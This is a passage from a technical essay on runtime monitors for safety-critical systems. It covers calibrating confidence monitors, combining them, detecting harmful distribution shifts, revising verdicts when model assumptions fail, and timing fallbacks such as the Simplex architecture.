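A monitor is calibrated if its assumption holds in 80% of the cases where it reports a confidence of 0.8, and likewise for every other value. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual frequency, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap at any reported value. Ruchkin and colleagues add a conservative calibration error, which counts only gaps where the confidence is too high, because overconfidence endangers a safety-critical system. To reduce these errors, they fit a two-parameter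 curve to recorded outputs and outcomes, and they can weight the fit to penalise overconfidence more heavily.

Low confidence in the assumptions predicts danger only if runs that violate them are usually unsafe. Let e₁ be an upper bound on the chance that a real run is safe when the model cannot reproduce it, and let e₂ be the corresponding bound for runs that the model can reproduce but the assumptions exclude. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that when the assumptions are violated, the chance of safety is at most e₁ + e₂. With e₁ = 0.05 and e₂ = 0.10, at most 15% of the violating runs are safe. If both bounds refer to the same distribution of runs, the chance of safety is a weighted average of the chances in the two cases, so it cannot exceed the larger bound, here 10%.

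This result makes a warning informative. The verification supports high confidence because it guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. The combined monitor therefore overestimates the chance of safety by no more than it overestimates the chance that the assumptions hold.

### Multiply or average

If safety requires two assumptions to hold and their monitors output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the product is 0.18 and the average is 0.55. If the monitors are calibrated, the probability that both assumptions hold is at most 0.2, the probability of the less likely one, so 0.55 is far too high.

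The product also has a lower error bound. Let c₁ and c₂ be the maximum calibration errors of monitors M₁ and M₂. Under several independence conditions, the expected calibration error of the product is at most √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂, or 4c₁c₂ if that is larger. With errors of 0.05 and output variances of 0.04, this bound is about 0.14. The corresponding bound for a weighted average includes the larger weight, which is at least one half, so with equal weights and the same errors it is about 0.60.

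But the product can still be overconfident. When the product is x, its other bound guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least (x − c₁)(x − c₂). If x is 0.8 and the calibration errors c₁ and c₂ are both 0.05, the guaranteed probability is 56%. With perfectly calibrated monitors, it would be 64%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also test the squared product, which is lower.

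The first case study is a simulated car with a weak engine that must climb a hill within 110 steps by first gathering speed on the opposite slope. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor noise were in the verified region. The other checks whether the last six observations fit the model, which assumes the less steep of two possible hills. The second case study is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimates the vehicle's position and heading, and the other tests the model of its motion. In about a third of the runs, a fin gets stuck and the model becomes wrong.

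The table gives results for predicting safety itself. "Ranking" is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Monitor | Car: expected calibration error | Car: ranking | Underwater vehicle: expected calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
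| Model fit only | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

The product clearly improves on both single monitors for the car, but for the underwater vehicle it is hardly better calibrated than the state monitor alone. The underwater vehicle's 3,880 samples come from only 194 runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Violated assumptions did predict failure, since only 18% of the car's violating cases and 6% of the underwater vehicle's were safe.

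When Ruchkin and colleagues penalised overconfidence more heavily, the product stopped being overconfident about the underwater vehicle's safety, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.310. The weighted average was then better calibrated than the product in both studies. For the car, the product's worst overconfidence fell only from 0.180 to 0.176, because the model-fit monitor had become less conservative at its highest outputs. A designer should therefore check the error in the range of confidence values the system will act on, as well as the average error.

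### When monitors err together

The product of the confidences treats the assumptions as independent given the combined confidence. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and are independent, both hold with probability 0.81. If they always fail together because of a common cause, both hold with probability 0.9, so the product is too low. If they never fail together, both hold with probability 0.8, so the product is slightly too high.

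Shared causes are much more dangerous when safety needs only one of two assumptions to hold, as with redundant sensors. Two independent sensors that each work with probability 0.9 both fail in 1% of cases. If fog causes every failure and always disables both, they fail together in 10% of cases. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that assuming independence may not be conservative when violations share a cause, and this warning applies when only one assumption has to hold.

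Errors in the monitors themselves are a separate problem. Both underwater monitors use the same heading and range measurements, so a biased sensor could make both report a confidence of 0.95 while both assumptions are false. The product, 0.90, would not show the shared error. The remedy is to record both monitors on the same runs, including runs with deliberately induced faults, and fit the combination to these data. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate do this, which may explain their advantage on the underwater vehicle. But the calibration holds only while the mix of conditions stays the same, so the monitor again depends on the assumption that inputs resemble earlier data. If fog was rare in the recordings but is common in operation, the fitted confidence is too high.

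Evidence accumulated by betting tests on the same errors needs to be averaged, not multiplied. If two such tests each have a wealth of 40, their product is 1,600, but the evidence is still only 40. Multiplying would count it twice and break the false-alarm bound. The average of two valid wealth processes on one stream remains valid however strongly they depend on each other. If only one of them grows, averaging halves the evidence, which takes about 14 more events to make up at a growth rate of 0.05 per event.

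### Shifts that a detector cannot find

No detector is guaranteed to detect every input distribution that differs from the training data. Any detector that judges inputs one at a time must accept most ordinary ones. If the system keeps receiving only a few of these accepted inputs, the distribution has changed greatly, but the detector never raises an alarm. A sequential test can detect the repetition, but a different distribution that is close enough to the original can escape detection for arbitrarily long. For example, if the natural log of the evidence grows by 0.0001 per event, a test with a false-alarm bound of 0.001 takes about 69,000 events to raise an alarm.

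Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing inputs to a score generally loses information about the change and so lengthens the delay in detecting it. Only the ratio of an input's probability after the change to its probability before keeps all the information, and nobody knows this ratio in advance.

These results rule out a universal detector, but one designed for specific changes may still be useful. Designers can list the changes that would do harm, such as fog, a scratched lens or a replaced sensor, simulate each one, and measure the detection delay. They can then make a testable claim, such as "detects heavy fog within 60 images in 95% of trials", instead of the untestable "detects out-of-distribution inputs".

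### Harmless alarms and harmful silence

Many changes in the inputs do no harm. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the inputs change but the predictions don't get worse. In an experiment with medical-expenditure data, they shifted the population so that a model's prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before, but a standard conformal martingale still raised an alarm.

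WATCH estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and reweights the earlier data to match. It then tests whether the new observations are consistent with the reweighted data. In experiments on images, WATCH raised no alarm when more than half the images were clean and the rest were slightly brightened, while the standard martingale did. WATCH raised an alarm when only 30% were clean and the rest were strongly brightened. Because the test also depends on the estimated weights, an alarm can mean that the weights are wrong.

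Another way to avoid alarms about harmless changes is to test the error rate directly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) summarises a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that does this when the correct answers are available. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a chosen tolerance. This average reacts slowly. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the error rate is 3% for 10,000 events and then rises to 10%. The average reaches the limit only after another 4,000 events, and an alarm before then would count as false. The gambler in the earlier example tests the stronger assumption that the error probability never exceeds 5%, so she can react to the recent errors.

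Conformal martingales can also be faster than the running-error test. On three datasets, with a false-alarm bound of 0.01, Prinster and colleagues measured average delays of about 115 to 190 events for the martingales and 475 to 813 for the running-error test. The martingales' delays correspond to a log-growth of very roughly 0.02 to 0.04 per event. When both methods controlled the average run length instead, the martingales' advantage was much smaller, and on a bicycle-rental dataset both took about 155 events.

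Conversely, a harmful change can leave the inputs looking normal. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a new microbe that makes sepsis more severe in children. The patients' ages and measurements are the same as before, but the model's predictions are now wrong. If the distribution of inputs has not changed, no test that uses only inputs can detect the problem. WATCH therefore runs one test on inputs alone and another that also uses the outcomes. If only the second raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This is not proof, though, because the input test may just be slower to raise an alarm.

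To avoid needing outcomes, Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict which inputs the first will get badly wrong, and track how often it flags one. The second model can be crude. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, yet it caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error inputs, and usually at most a quarter of its flags were wrong. Their false-alarm guarantee requires that low-error inputs get flagged no more often in operation than in calibration. They don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. The method suits a model known to be weak on certain groups of inputs, when the danger is that those groups become more common. It cannot detect the new microbe, because the second model also sees only the inputs. A designer who needs to detect such changes has to obtain some correct answers,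 for example by having a person label a random sample.

### When the test's own assumptions fail

The bound from Ville's inequality is guaranteed only if the bets are fair. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting systems that keep learning after deployment and monitor their own errors. Each forecast covers the next 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. A single unusual outcome can therefore raise 96 scores in a row, letting the gambler win repeatedly on one event.

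This effect was isolated in a simulation where nothing changed and the scoring rule was correct. The false-alarm bound was 5%, so on average at most 3 of 60 runs should have raised an alarm. Only 2 or 3 did when each forecast had fresh outcomes, but 58 or 59 did when the forecasts shared outcomes. On real data such as weather and electricity records, the standard test raised an alarm in all 180 runs.

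Using only every 96th score restores the guarantee in the simulation, and it greatly reduced the number of alarms on the real data, but it also slows the test. If each score used still adds 0.05, the 138 scores needed for an alarm at the 0.001 bound take more than 13,000 time steps.

Learning can also hide a real change. The adaptive forecaster in their study adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal again. An unchanged copy of the original model continued to make large errors, so it is better to monitor the copy. But the copy's errors are dependent too and raised alarms even with no learner in the loop, so the designer has to space them out as well.

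Earlier versions of WATCH claimed that its weighted ranks are independent, but omitted a condition needed for this to hold. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations, in which each rank has the right distribution by itself but two of them depend on each other. They added the missing condition and report that it holds in the setting they use in practice.

Designers can catch gross failures of this kind by running the complete monitor, including any learning and resets, on recordings of healthy operation. Sixty independent recordings are plenty to expose a test that raises an alarm in 58 of them, but confirming a bound of 0.001 would take about 3,000 recordings without an alarm, by the same arithmetic as for probes. For bounds that strict, designers have to rely on the proof and so check each of its conditions against how the scores are actually produced.

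## Deciding what each verdict becomes when an assumption fails

After an assumption fails, a monitor may keep a verdict of true or false only if the verdict also follows from assumptions that the run has not refuted. Any other verdict has to change, but "out-of-model" alone does not determine the new verdict. In the "p until q" example, the property was true when both p and q occurred and the monitor returned "out-of-model". In the request example, the property was still undecided when the late acknowledgement arrived, and in the example with resets below, the property is false. Always translating "out-of-model" into one of these verdicts would misreport the other two cases, so the designer needs a second monitor that does not use the failed assumption.

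### The retention rule

Let u be the events so far, and let B be the set of traces that satisfy every assumption the monitor still relies on. B must contain at least one continuation of u. Suppose the monitor has returned "false".

If every continuation of u in B violates the property, "false" is correct whenever B holds. Later events only remove continuations, so they cannot change this, and the monitor can keep the verdict.

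If some continuation of u in B satisfies the property, the actual run may be that continuation, since neither the events nor the remaining assumptions exclude it. The monitor would then reject a correct run if it kept "false", so it has to withdraw the verdict. The proof for "true" is the same with "satisfies" and "violates" exchanged.

A monitor can withdraw a "false" verdict when assumption A fails and still satisfy the postulate that it never retracts a verdict, provided it stores the condition with the verdict. The full verdict was "false, if A holds", which remains correct after A fails. The mistake is to display "false" without that condition.

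The rule protects only against failures that a check can detect, so it never requires a monitor to withdraw a verdict that depends on a liveness assumption, such as the early "false" on the bottling line. The operator can judge such a verdict only if the screen also shows the assumption.

### Why out-of-model is the highest verdict

Cimatti and colleagues order the four verdicts by how far each narrows the set of possible runs. "Inconclusive" is at the bottom because both satisfying and violating runs remain possible. "True" and "false" are side by side above it, since "true" leaves only satisfying runs and "false" leaves only violating ones. "Out-of-model" is at the top because no runs remain.

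Two results follow. Without resets, the verdict never moves down as events arrive. And if one assumption is stronger than another, meaning that it allows only some of the other's runs, its monitor never returns a lower verdict on the same observations. Cimatti and colleagues omit the proofs, and instead used a model checker to confirm both results on generated monitors. The argument for the second result is short, though. Take the runs that fit the observations under the weaker assumption, and remove those that the stronger one excludes:

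- If no run was left before, none is left now, so "out-of-model" stays "out-of-model".
- If all the runs satisfied the property, the remaining ones do too, so "true" stays "true" or becomes "out-of-model". The same holds for "false".
- If there were runs of both kinds, any verdict is possible, and none is lower than "inconclusive".

The first result has the same proof, with a new observation removing the runs instead of a stronger assumption.

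Dropping an assumption can therefore turn "true" into "inconclusive", but never into "false" at the same event. If two monitors under different assumptions return "true" and "false" after the same events, no run that begins with those events can satisfy both assumptions, because it would have to both satisfy and violate the property. At least one of the assumptions has therefore failed, even if neither monitor has reached "out-of-model". Tian reports that Henzinger and Saraç call two assumptions compatible for a property if such a contradiction can never arise, even when one verdict comes later than the other.

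### Monitors in layers

A designer can use this order to keep as many verdicts as the rule permits. Choose a series of assumptions, each weaker than the one before, and end with no assumption at all. Run one monitor for each, and after every event do the following:

1. Ignore the monitors that have returned "out-of-model".
2. Display the verdict of the strongest remaining assumption.
3. Label it with the weakest assumption whose monitor returns the same verdict.

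Monitors that remain after the first step cannot contradict each other. When their verdicts are ordered from the strongest assumption to the weakest, any conclusive verdicts come first and are all the same, and any others are "inconclusive". If one monitor gives "true" and another gives "false", either the code has a bug or the assumptions are not nested as the designer thought. Comparing the verdicts therefore also tests the monitors, and it takes little computation.

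The label matters because the strongest monitor may return a verdict that doesn't depend on any assumption. If the assumption-free monitor also returns "false", the label should be "events only", and the operator can treat the violation as established as long as the input is sound.

The assumption-free monitor is useful only if it can observe what the property is about. Tian gives two ways to write the requirement for the bottling line, first that the bottle at position 2 must contain both ingredients, and second that no filling fault ever occurs. The monitor can't observe faults directly, but under the model it can infer them from missing ingredients, so both versions work equally well. Without the model, the second version is inconclusive forever, while the first still becomes false when a faulty bottle reaches position 2. If two versions are equivalent under the assumption, the designer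 should choose the one that mentions only observable variables.

The assumption-free monitor still depends on sound input. If a sequence number shows that an event was lost, the monitor can keep displaying only the verdicts that remain valid despite the loss.

### What the layers cost

For finite-state monitors with precomputed tables, each layer adds one table and one lookup per event. The extra memory is usually modest because a weaker assumption often has a simpler model, and the assumption-free monitor has none. Layers add more time when a solver computes the verdicts. The water-tank monitor took about 0.15 seconds per reading for each property, so three layers of similar difficulty would take nearly half a second.

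The number of layers depends on how many combinations of failures the designer wants to cover. Covering every combination of ten separate assumptions takes 1,024 monitors. Dropping the assumptions one at a time in a fixed order takes only 11, but it works well only if the assumptions fail in roughly that order. If the assumption dropped last is the first to fail, every layer except the assumption-free one becomes out-of-model, although the other nine assumptions may still hold.

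A better choice is to run 12 monitors: one with all ten assumptions, ten that each omit a different one, and one with none. After any single failure, one of them still uses the other nine assumptions. After two failures, only the assumption-free monitor is left. These layers are not all nested, so two of the ten monitors that omit one assumption can contradict each other once the run has refuted the full set. If they do, the program should display the assumption-free verdict.

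### "p never occurs" with a reset

After a reset, the monitor evaluates the property from the current event onwards but remembers what it has observed. Cimatti and colleagues introduced resets because a monitor that has returned "false" is otherwise of no more use, even after the operators have dealt with the fault. They illustrate resets with the property "p never occurs" under the assumption "p occurs at most once".

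The table adds two layers to their example, one that allows p twice and one without any assumption.

| Event | p at most once | p at most twice | No assumption | Displayed verdict and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no p | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| p | false | false | false | false, events only |
| reset, no p | true | inconclusive | inconclusive | true, if p occurs at most once |
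| p | out-of-model | false | false | false, events only |
| reset, no p | out-of-model | true | inconclusive | true, if p occurs at most twice |
| p | out-of-model | out-of-model | false | false, events only |

The first p violates the property under every assumption. After the reset, the strongest assumption rules out another p, so the monitor that uses it returns "true". The second p then violates both that assumption and the property, which the monitor has been evaluating since the reset. If a program translated "out-of-model" into "inconclusive", the operator would see "true" become "inconclusive" at an event that the assumption-free monitor correctly reports as a violation.

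The fifth row shows a weakness of the layers. The monitor has just returned a wrong "true", and after the next reset it does so again based on a slightly weaker assumption. A weaker assumption is at least as likely to hold as a stronger one, but it can become very unlikely once the stronger one has failed. Suppose "at most once" holds with probability 0.95 and "at most twice" with probability 0.96. Then p occurs exactly twice with probability 0.01 and more than once with probability 0.05. After the second p, "at most twice" therefore holds with probability 0.01/0.05, or 20%.

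A layer is worth adding if there is a separate reason to believe it. If "at most once" holds because a fuse can blow only once, a second p shows that the fuse did not work, and there is no reason to expect a limit of two. But if the supply also contains only two charges, "at most twice" is still credible after the fuse fails.

### Records for several assumptions

A monitor that uses many assumptions can store each verdict with the sets of assumptions that are enough to justify it. Each set should be minimal, so that the verdict no longer follows from the set if any assumption is removed.

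Suppose the property is "the valve stays closed", and the monitor uses two assumptions:

- A: once the lockout lamp lights, it stays lit and the valve stays closed.
- B: once the pump shuts down, it stays off and the valve stays closed.

After the lamp has lit and the pump has shut down, either A or B alone is enough to conclude "true", so the record contains two sets, {A} and {B}. If the lamp goes out while the valve is still closed, A has failed, but the monitor can keep "true" because it still follows from B. If the pump then restarts, B has failed too and the verdict becomes inconclusive. The verdict becomes false only if the valve opens.

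A simpler program would record every assumption that was active when it issued the verdict, here the single set {A, B}, and withdraw "true" as soon as the lamp went out. This is safe, but it discards verdicts that are still justified, and with many assumptions it may leave the monitor with few verdicts. Johan de Kleer described the more precise bookkeeping for general reasoning programs in 1986 and called it assumption-based truth maintenance.

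The program can find one minimal set by removing each assumption in turn and restoring it if the verdict no longer follows. With ten assumptions, this takes ten replays of the stored trace, each under a reduced set. Finding all the minimal sets can take much longer, since there can be up to 252 of them. One set is enough to apply the retention rule safely. If an assumption in that set fails, the program can search for another set before withdrawing the verdict.

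Some failures show that a set of assumptions cannot all be true, but not which of them are false. After a crash, for example, "a crashed worker sends no more heartbeats" and "every worker sends heartbeats forever" cannot both hold, though either could hold alone. The monitor must then stop using them together. If a verdict follows from each assumption separately, the monitor can keep it on the weaker assumption that at least one of them is true. If the verdict follows from only one, the monitor has no evidence for that assumption over the other, so it should either show the verdict as conditional on that assumption or not show it.

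### Verdicts issued before the alarm

An alarm also affects the monitor's earlier verdicts. Which ones it affects depends on whether the assumption concerns the whole run or only the conditions at each moment.

The assumption "p occurs at most once" covers the whole run. If it fails, every verdict that depended on it loses its justification, including those the monitor issued before the second p. In the request example, the monitor returned "false" before the late acknowledgement, when the run had not yet broken the assumption. Withdrawing only the verdicts issued after the failure would leave that "false" in place.

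The assumption that the camera images resemble the training images applies to each moment separately. If fog arrives at noon, the morning's verdicts remain as justified as before, and only those issued since noon are in doubt. But the alarm may come much later than noon, and it doesn't show when the fog arrived, so the designer has to choose how far back to treat verdicts as doubtful.

The detection delays from the previous section can guide this choice. For the betting test and an error rate of 14%, going back 260 events would cover most cases, since 260 is two standard deviations above the average delay. But at an error rate of 10%, even the average delay is longer than 260 events, and no fixed window covers every smaller change. The designer should choose the smallest change that would do harm, measure its delay in trials, and set the window to cover the delay in 95% or 99% of them.

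To correct earlier verdicts, the program needs a log of the event number, the verdict, the assumptions behind it and its recipients. For a property of the whole run, one entry per change of verdict is enough. A monitor that gives a verdict on each image or action has to log every verdict, and with a window of 260 events, an alarm puts up to 260 of them in doubt. The program must then send the correction to each recipient, because a change on the monitor's own screen does not reach a program that has already read the old verdict.

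Correcting a verdict does not undo an action already taken on it, so verdicts that trigger irreversible actions may need a waiting period. With the flawed water-tank model, a controller that waited one step after "false" would have received "out-of-model" and would not have shut down the healthy tank. But waiting uses up the time that the assumption gained. If the bottling line has to wait four states before acting on a verdict, it acts no earlier than it would with the assumption-free monitor, and the designer might as well use that monitor instead.

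### Alarms that may be false

A statistical alarm does not refute an assumption, so the retention rule does not strictly require the monitor to withdraw anything, but ignoring the alarm would make the test pointless. A sensible compromise is to suspend the assumption. The program then displays the verdict of the strongest layer that doesn't use the assumption, but keeps the other monitors running with their belief sets intact. If someone investigates and finds that the alarm was false, the program can restore the suspended verdicts without having lost any history.

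When a false alarm removes an assumption that is true, the order of the verdicts ensures that a conclusive verdict can only become "inconclusive", never its opposite. The monitor is less informative for a while but gives no new wrong verdicts, whereas a missed alarm can leave a wrong verdict in place.

Whether to suspend an assumption automatically depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With about ten false alarms for every true one, as in the earlier example of rare faulty deployments, suspending the assumption at every alarm is worthwhile if relying on a false assumption does more than about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary suspension. This condition is easy to meet if a suspension only sends a message to an operator, and harder to meet if it stops a production line.

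The bounds on false alarms also add up across tests. If ten assumptions each have a test with a bound of 0.001, the chance of ever suspending a true assumption is guaranteed only to be at most 0.01. Each restart of a test after someone dismisses its alarm adds another 0.001 to that bound. A designer who wants a bound for the whole system should divide it in advance among the tests and their expected restarts.

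The display should not show a suspended assumption as "out-of-model", because operators may stop taking that verdict seriously after several false alarms.

### Whether a reset can leave out-of-model

As the "p until q" example showed, the 2019 paper by Cimatti and colleagues is inconsistent about whether a reset can clear an out-of-model verdict. A remark implies that it can, but the algorithm rules this out. The paper's definition supports the algorithm. The verdict is "out-of-model" whenever no allowed run fits all the observations, and observations from before a reset still count because a reset changes only the event from which the monitor evaluates the property. The paper's state machine for "p at most once" also has no transition out of the out-of-model state.

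Later documents mostly support the same conclusion. Cimatti and colleagues' slides for the 2019 conference give the same example without the remark. Tian's thesis repeats the remark, but a later chapter states that a monitor keeps the verdict "out-of-model" once it reaches it, so the program can skip all further computation.

The thesis also distinguishes the soft reset described so far, which keeps the history, from a hard reset, which restarts the monitor from its initial state and discards everything it has observed. The monitor can leave "out-of-model" only through a hard reset. The *NuRV 2.0.0 User Manual* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2022) lists separate input values for the two resets in the generated C code, 1 for hard and 2 for soft, so a recovery program that sends the wrong number will either leave the monitor in "out-of-model" or erase its history.

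Generated code should be tested to check that an "out-of-model" verdict persists. In Tian's code skeleton, an event with no matching transition sets the output to "out-of-model" but leaves the stored location unchanged. A program that followed the skeleton exactly would process the next event as if the violation had never happened. In the example with p, it would return "out-of-model" at the second p and "true" at the next event without p, although p has occurred since the reset. A test can catch this error by breaking the assumption, sending an event that would have been acceptable before the violation, and checking that the verdict is still "out-of-model". Until the code passes, the surrounding program should store the first "out-of-model" verdict.

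NuRV generates monitors at several levels, and a level 1 monitor stops at the first conclusive verdict. According to the manual, such monitors are fully functional only if the assumption never fails and nobody resets them. A designer who wants a conditional "true" to change to "out-of-model" therefore needs at least level 2, and level 3 if the monitor must also accept soft resets. The C code names the out-of-model value RV_ERROR and lists it next to the codes for an invalid argument and an invalid location, so a calling program that simply retries after every error would miss that the assumption has failed.

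### Returning to service

Cimatti and colleagues place a recovery component between the monitor's output and its reset input. When the monitor returns "false", the component takes countermeasures and then sends a soft reset so that the monitor can report the next violation. This works as long as the assumption holds, but if a request is open when the reset arrives, the monitor no longer checks whether it is acknowledged. It evaluates the property "every request is followed by an acknowledgement" only for later requests. The component should therefore record open requests before it resets the monitor, or wait until there are none.

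After an "out-of-model" verdict, the component needs a new assumption, and a hard reset sets one implicitly. In the example with p, a hard reset after the second p changes the assumption from "at most once" to "at most once since the restart", which allows a third p. The assumption may also describe a starting state that no longer applies. The water-tank model starts at 0 degrees, so a hard reset at 60 degrees immediately produces "out-of-model" again.

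A designer can avoid this by restarting the monitor with a second version of the model, one that can begin in any state from which an allowed run can continue. At 60 degrees, the restarted monitor allows for both a heater that is on and one that has failed, and later readings show which is right. The monitor starts with less information than it had before the assumption failed, so some verdicts will come later, but it doesn't rely on a history that the run has contradicted.

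Anyone reinstating the assumption should first know why it failed. In *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues consider identifying causes essential for recovery. They note that traditional model-based diagnosis explains departures from normal behaviour rather than violations of a particular property. Both kinds of explanation matter here because an assumption can fail while the property still holds.

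Tian describes an extended monitor that returns example runs that fit the observations, along with its verdict. If the verdict is "inconclusive", it returns one run that satisfies the property and one that violates it. If the verdict is "true" or "false", it returns a single run. If the verdict is "out-of-model", it returns none, because no allowed run fits the observations, so operators get no explanation just when they need one. A weaker layer that is still active can then return a run that fits the observations, and comparing this run with the failed assumption shows which of the assumption's rules the run breaks. In the tank example, a layer that allows repairs would return a run in which someone repaired the heater. This is one possible explanation, and others may fit equally well.

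If the operators find and remove the cause, they can reinstate the assumption for the period after the repair. If they find no cause, a trial period can give some evidence that the assumption holds again. During the trial, the monitor computes verdicts with the assumption in the background but displays only verdicts that don't depend on it. As with probes, 299 independent trials without a failure are evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials would probably not show up in them.

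### Grades in place of verdicts

Another response to a failed assumption is to use verdicts that did not need it in the first place. Mascle and colleagues do this with robust linear temporal logic, which replaces true and false with five grades. For "always p", the grades from best to worst are:

1. p holds at every position.
2. p fails at some positions but holds at every position from some point on.
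3. p keeps failing but also holds infinitely often.
4. p holds at least once, but only finitely often.
5. p never holds.

The monitor returns the grades that are still possible. Once p has both held and failed, it excludes the best and worst grades and leaves the three in the middle. It cannot narrow these further, because which one applies depends on the infinite future.

Grading makes every formula in the cited experiment monitorable, but this result is weaker than it sounds, because a formula counts as monitorable if, at every point, at least one grade has been excluded or still can be. For "every request is followed by an acknowledgement", the grades describe how often a position is in order, meaning that it holds no request or is followed by an acknowledgement. The first event that is not a request shows that at least one position is in order, which excludes the worst grade, and no later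 event can exclude another. An operator learns almost nothing from this monitor, whereas a monitor that uses a justified assumption can give a definite answer.

Robust logic is more useful for describing what a system must still guarantee after an assumption fails temporarily. In the robust version of "if always a, then always b", a single failure of a is no longer enough to make the formula true. The formula gets the best grade only if b's grade is at least as high as a's. If a fails a few times and then holds forever, b may also fail a few times but must then hold forever too. If b keeps failing instead, the formula gets the third grade. No finite run can determine which of these grades will apply in the end, so robust logic is mainly a better way to write the requirement.

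Other proposals divide "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the property would hold if the run ended now. For the request property, the verdict is "presumably false" while a request is open and "presumably true" otherwise, so it can change at every event. Tian objects that without further information there is no reason to think that a presumably true property is more likely to end up true. These verdicts are better read as showing whether any obligation is unfinished, which is useful to a recovery component that has to decide when to send a reset.

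None of these scales can replace the label. "True, if p occurs at most once" and "true, events only" would sit at the same point on any scale from true to false, but a second occurrence of p refutes the assumption behind the first verdict and doesn't affect the other. A monitor's output should therefore have separate fields for the verdict, the assumptions it depends on, the assumptions that have failed or are suspended, and the event from which the monitor is evaluating the property. A program that reads only the verdict field will work until an assumption fails, and will then act on whatever verdict the field contains.

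## Choosing a fallback that starts in time

Changing a verdict is enough if nobody will do anything irreversible before reading the change. If a monitor withdraws the verdict "every service deleted its expired records", an auditor can still check the records next week. But if a moving car relies on a verdict, changing the verdict to "inconclusive" does not change the car's speed or course. In such cases, the system also needs a fallback, such as braking, holding position or refusing requests.

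### The timing condition

The fallback must take control while it can still prevent the harm. Let D be the detection delay and S the switching time, which runs from the alarm until the fallback is in control. Let T be the time from the violation to the last moment at which the fallback can prevent the harm. The fallback starts in time if D + S < T.

T depends on the fallback as well as the hazard. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. A network recognises the light, and a run-time guard starts a fail-safe action when an image falls outside the regions where the network's answer is proved. Suppose the light turns red just as fog takes the images outside those regions. A car travelling at 12 m/s that slows by 5 m/s every second takes 2.4 seconds to stop, so T is 0.6 seconds. If the guard needs three frames at ten frames per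 second and switching takes 0.1 seconds, D + S is 0.4 seconds and the car stops in time.

A betting test that gains 0.5 in log-evidence per frame needs 14 frames for a false-alarm bound of 0.001. That makes D + S 1.5 seconds, which is too long. But if the car always approaches lights at 7 m/s, it stops in 1.4 seconds and T rises to 1.6 seconds, so the same test is fast enough. Designers can often gain more by making the system easier to stop than by speeding up the alarm.

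For D and S, the designer should use the longest delays to be covered, not the averages.

### An alarm that takes 138 events

Suppose a system acts every 2 seconds and relies on the earlier betting test, which takes an average of 138 events to raise an alarm at an error rate of 14%. The average delay is then 276 seconds, and a delay two standard deviations above the average is about 520 seconds. Both leave plenty of time if the danger is a tank that takes an hour to overflow.

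If the system makes irreversible payments, T is the time until the next wrong payment goes out, which may be less than 2 seconds. On average, the system has made 138 payments by the time the alarm goes off, about 19 of them wrong. With the false-alarm bound loosened to 0.05, the average delay is still 60 payments, or two minutes. Even an alarm after a single payment would be too late to stop that payment, because the test uses the payment's outcome.

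An irreversible action therefore needs an exact check before it happens. For a payment, the check could be that the amount is below a limit and the recipient is on an approved list. If no exact check covers the danger, the system should refuse by default and act only with explicit approval.

Sometimes the designer can make the action reversible for a while instead. If the system holds every payment for ten minutes, an alarm after 520 seconds leaves 80 seconds to cancel all the payments made since the violation. But at an error rate of 10%, the alarm takes 670 seconds on average, and about 35 payments would have gone out before it. The designer should set the holding time the same way as the window for doubtful verdicts in the previous section.

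### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, includes the timing condition in its switching rule. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler trusted controller, and a decision module that chooses between them.

The choice depends on the recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of states that satisfy all safety limits and from which the trusted controller keeps the system inside the set forever. A car one metre from a wall may be within its safety limits, but if it is moving towards the wall at 20 m/s, it is not in the recoverable region. In each control cycle:

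1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the action would lead to by the next cycle.
3. If that state is recoverable, the system carries out the action.
4. If it isn't, the trusted controller takes over from the current state.

The last step works because the current state is recoverable. The decision module confirmed this in the previous cycle before it allowed the previous action. If the system starts in the recoverable region and the predictions are right, it stays there.

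A rule that needs less computation shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one cycle, so it doesn't have to predict the effect of each action. The system switches to the trusted controller when the current state leaves the smaller region. A robot that can drift sideways at 1.5 m/s and has a cycle of 0.05 seconds needs a margin of 7.5 centimetres. If the trusted controller takes one more cycle to gain control, the margin has to double.

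### A proof that did not cover the real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) applied Simplex to a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. To find the recoverable region, they divided the possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell, a program tried to prove that the trusted controller would keep the robot within the limit and bring it close to the path within 3.5 seconds.

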